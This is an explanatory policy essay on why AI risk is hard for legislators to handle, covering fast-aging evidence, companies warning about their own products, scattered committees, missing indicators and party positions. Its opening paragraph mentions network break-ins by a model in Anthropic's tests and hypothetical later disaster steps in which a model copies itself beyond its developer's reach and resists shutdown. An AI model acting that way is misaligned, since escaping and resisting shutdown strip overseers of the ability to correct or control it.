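AI researchers can count the first steps of some disasters, as Anthropic did with the break-ins during its test runs. But nobody has comparable figures for the later steps, such as a model copying itself beyond its developer's reach and resisting shutdown, so researchers can't multiply the probabilities of the steps to estimate how likely the whole disaster is.

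Experts on the other policy problems also had more evidence. Epidemiologists could study the influenza of 1918, and financial regulators could examine many banking crises. Climate scientists had no past case of rapid man-made warming, but they had a measured trend and well-tested physics. The claimed difference therefore holds for loss of control and extinction, which have neither past cases nor a tested model, but not for AI-assisted hacking, fraud or fake images, which have already harmed people.

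A death toll does not guarantee lasting attention, as COVID-19 showed. Some legislators will also act without one. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has argued that Congress can't ignore even a one in 1,000 chance that AI ends humanity.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Developers release models much faster than legislatures pass laws. By Stanford HAI's count, American developers had released 237 models by 2018 and 1,618 by 2025, an average of about 197 a year, or nearly 400 per two-year Congress. Chinese developers released about 233 a year between 2022 and 2025.

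Most of these models are too small to worry a safety researcher, so the growth of the best models' abilities is a better guide. In April 2026 British ministers gave a doubling time of four months, down from eight. The growth over any period is:

growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

A policy adviser told Carvão and colleagues that an idea typically takes two to five years to mature in Congress. The table compares that range with the six months between a test and a hearing.

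| Time since the test | If abilities double every 8 months | If abilities double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, at a hearing | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years, one full Congress | 8 times | 64 times |
| 5 years, the adviser's upper figure | 181 times | about 33,000 times |

The last row mainly shows that it is unwise to extend such a trend for five years, since shortages of data or computing power could slow it. The first row is more useful because it covers a period that matters to a committee. If a developer replaced its best model every four months, a committee that heard about a test after six months would be learning about a model that had already been replaced.

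An old test result can understate or exaggerate the current danger, depending on what it found. If a model could break into a network, its successors can probably do at least as much, so the old result probably understates the danger. A test showing that a model has a particular security flaw may exaggerate it, because the developer may have repaired the flaw, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. A committee that receives an old report needs to know which kind of finding it contains.

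Government plans for AI can go out of date as quickly as test results. Soon after Britain published its white paper on AI in March 2023, some members of the House of Lords argued that events had already made it outdated. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) quotes Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, who complained that years of preparation had produced only "toothless exhortation" by regulators.

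Evidence about a pandemic can become outdated as fast as evidence about AI. In 2021, a study of how well vaccines worked against one variant of COVID-19 could be out of date once the next variant spread. Health agencies face a slower version of this problem with influenza. Twice a year, the World Health Organization recommends which strains the vaccines should contain, and no legislature has to vote on the changes.

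California seems to be moving towards a similar solution. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more AI safety laws by mid-September 2026. One gives a state agency until 1 January 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors. If AI abilities doubled every four months, they would grow more than a hundredfold before that deadline. The register could still be useful, because the law does not depend on what any particular model could do in 2026. The wait is a bigger problem, because nobody has to register in the meantime.

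Evidence about AI goes out of date unusually fast compared with evidence about climate change, nuclear power or banking. Pandemics show that governments can cope with fast-changing evidence, at least when an agency already has the power to update its advice.

### Companies that warn about their own products

Regulators often depend on companies for evidence. Drug companies run most of the trials of their own medicines, and international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate some of their risks. AI developers likewise control test data, but America's AI testing centre, unlike a drug regulator, has no power to refuse approval when the evidence is poor.

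Industry has also become more prominent in Congress. Stanford HAI found that companies supplied 13 per cent of the witnesses at AI hearings in 2017–18 and 37 per cent in 2025. Academics' share fell from 26 to 15 per cent, and government's from 35 to 10 per cent. The early figures rest on few witnesses, with only five in 2017. Still, the fall in academics' share fits Dye's finding that they become less prominent as a subject becomes familiar.

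*Generative Influence*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, reports that more than 3,500 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Many of them may have mentioned AI only once.

Companies have asked for regulation before. Srinivas Parinandi, a political scientist who studies energy and AI policy, described an early example in the podcast interview *Making AI policy* (Grossmann, 2025). In the early twentieth century, local politicians kept electricity prices low to please voters, which left power companies unable to pay for improvements. The companies asked state governments to regulate them instead, and the states created utility commissions. OpenAI's appeal to Congress in September 2026 is similar in that a national law could spare it from dealing with different rules in every state. But OpenAI was also supporting several state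 bills at the time, so this cannot be its whole motive.

Some AI companies warn that their industry might kill everyone, yet they continue to build the product. This has no close parallel in other policy problems. Tobacco and oil companies played down their dangers. The nearest precedent is the biologists who called for a pause on some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, but most of them worked at universities and had no product to sell.

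AI companies' warnings about their own products are hard to judge. People usually believe a statement more when it hurts the speaker, and a company seems to hurt itself by calling its product dangerous. However, investors can also take the same warning as a sign that the product is powerful, and any rules that follow may hurt smaller rivals more than the company. A legislator can look instead at what a company gives up. Anthropic lost possible sales by withholding Mythos from general release, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay or a request for regulation.

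The companies do not lead the debate everywhere. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary findings suggest that academics steered the debate, that the debate had become more concerned with risk, and that politicians were relatively quiet. Sweden has no developer as influential as OpenAI, so politicians there may hear fewer warnings from companies. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) likewise concluded that experts drove the early American agenda, but its research ended before ChatGPT was released.

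### Many committees and no official number

AI bills are scattered across congressional committees, but less than people often suggest. In 2023–24, the Senate Commerce Committee received 33 of the 150 AI bills, House Energy and Commerce received 20, House Science 15, and two other Senate committees eight each. These five committees account for 84 referrals, which would be more than half of the bills if each went to only one committee.

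Congress divides some other subjects among committees at least as much as it divides AI. In 2004 the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 complained that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees. Climate policy involves energy, transport, farming and taxation. The House has twice created a select committee on climate, but neither could approve bills, partly because existing committees guarded their powers. House Democrats planning a select committee on AI wanted it to have subpoena power, but LaCasse wrote in September 2026 that they could have difficulty winning support from Democrats on committees that already oversee AI.

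Unlike several other policy problems, AI safety has no official indicator. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958. Governments publish unemployment figures every month, and many published deaths every day during the pandemic. Nuclear regulators rate accidents on an international scale from 0 to 7. These numbers help an issue get attention because a journalist can report a change without first explaining the measure.

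Many numbers describe AI, but none has that status. The doubling time in Britain's April letter came closest, but news reports disagreed about what was doubling. A count of incidents would be easier to understand, but it could rise just because companies were looking harder for incidents. Fixed tests stop being informative once every new model passes them.

Governments could fill much of this gap. In January 2026 the House passed a spending package that would stabilise or increase funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), which houses America's AI testing centre. But in August the Trump administration shared an outline of its voluntary security review with only a few companies and did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from left and right asked for them, and a non-profit group sued.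 Outsiders will not trust a number from the review if its method stays secret.

Financial regulation suggests that such a gap in measurement can close after a crisis. Before 2008, regulators had data on individual banks but no good measure of how one bank's failure could spread to others. Afterwards, they began to publish the results of yearly stress tests, which estimate whether large banks would survive a severe recession.

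### Where the parties stand

In January 2026 a researcher working alone used AI to survey what every member of Congress had said about advanced AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for statements, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 100. Separate scores measured how much each member focused on China, how concerned they were about human extinction or similar catastrophes, and how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

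Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 seemed to take AGI seriously. The researcher named ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, an independent. The survey described six of the ten Republicans, but only one of the ten Democrats, as mainly or only concerned with beating China. In Congress as a whole, most of the members with the highest scores for concern about catastrophe were Democrats, while members of both parties talked about China.

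The method has serious weaknesses. The researcher checked some of the quotations and scores by hand and called the scores noisy. No second person scored the same statements independently. A member who had spoken only in private meetings would look silent. Some of the labels rest on little evidence. For example, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is quoted as saying only that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies. Many people who doubt AGI would accept that.

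Later events allow a rough check of the survey. Five of the 14 members who led the best-known safety bills of 2026 were among the survey's 21: Lieu, Moran, Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders. The survey therefore identified some of the most active members but missed others, including Jay Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence. Its party pattern matched later events more closely, since most of the members who called for action in September were Democrats, with a few Republicans.

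Legislators' votes are better evidence than their statements. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. Two people read the bills and sorted them into two groups. The first protected consumers, and included a Colorado bill that made state agencies disclose their use of facial recognition. The second mostly promoted economic growth, and included a Utah bill that brought universities and companies together.

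They then analysed more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls. On consumer protection, their model gave a Democrat a 99.8 per cent chance of voting yes and a Republican 84 per cent. Most Republicans therefore supported these bills, at least those that reached a final vote. Votes on the other bills showed no clear party division.

Parinandi and colleagues also report that the parties became more divided on AI over the period, but the evidence for this is weaker. It rests on the same 32 roll calls, and if the terms in their footnote's formula are shares of each party, the formula would give a perfect party-line vote the same score as a unanimous one. This may only be a printing error.

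One study found that states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation rose. It suggests that legislators did not want voters to think they were helping a technology that destroys jobs. This does not fit well with some versions of the analysis, in which individual legislators were more likely to vote for AI bills in hard times. The pandemic may also explain part of the result, because it interrupted many legislatures in 2020, when unemployment rose sharply. The inflation finding rests on only about six yearly values, because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state.

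Later evidence only partly supports the party finding. Democrats were the main sponsors of 99 of the 150 AI bills in Congress in 2023–24, but 54 of the bills had sponsors from both parties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI rules. The next month Parinandi, who called his own study "already dated", told Grossmann that many Democrats had become hesitant to regulate AI because they wanted investment in data centres.

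The economic finding is harder to test. Debate about AI and work nearly doubled as a share of parliamentary speech about AI, and state bills multiplied, so fear of job losses has not kept legislators away from the subject. The study could still be right, because talking about a problem is easier than passing a law. A proper test would compare states where unemployment has risen since 2023 with states where it has fallen.

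Unsettled party positions are normal for a new issue. In 1988 the Republican George H. W. Bush campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. By 2009, only eight House Republicans voted for a major climate bill. British Conservatives were also divided on AI in 2023. Their government promised light regulation, while the Conservative MP Damian Collins argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

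### What is unusual about AI

Responsibility for a new technology is often split among several committees, and political parties often have no settled position on it, though on AI they may come to one. Governments also often depend on companies for data about new technologies. AI differs for now in lacking an indicator, but governments could create one. Forecasts are a normal basis for policy, but forecasts of the most extreme AI harms are not supported by past cases or a tested model.

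The stronger differences are that evidence about AI goes out of date faster and that companies warn about a product they continue to build. Both are partly differences of degree. Parinandi points out that renewable energy technology got ahead of policy about 25 years ago, and that policymakers learned enough over time to catch up. Catching up may be harder with AI, because fewer companies control it and its abilities have been growing faster.

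AI lacks an indicator like global temperature, and the speed of AI progress also makes one harder to supply. A yearly temperature figure works well because global temperature changes only slightly from year to year. If AI abilities doubled every four months, they would be about eight times the last yearly figure by the time the next one came out. An official AI statistic would have to appear several times a year, as unemployment figures do.
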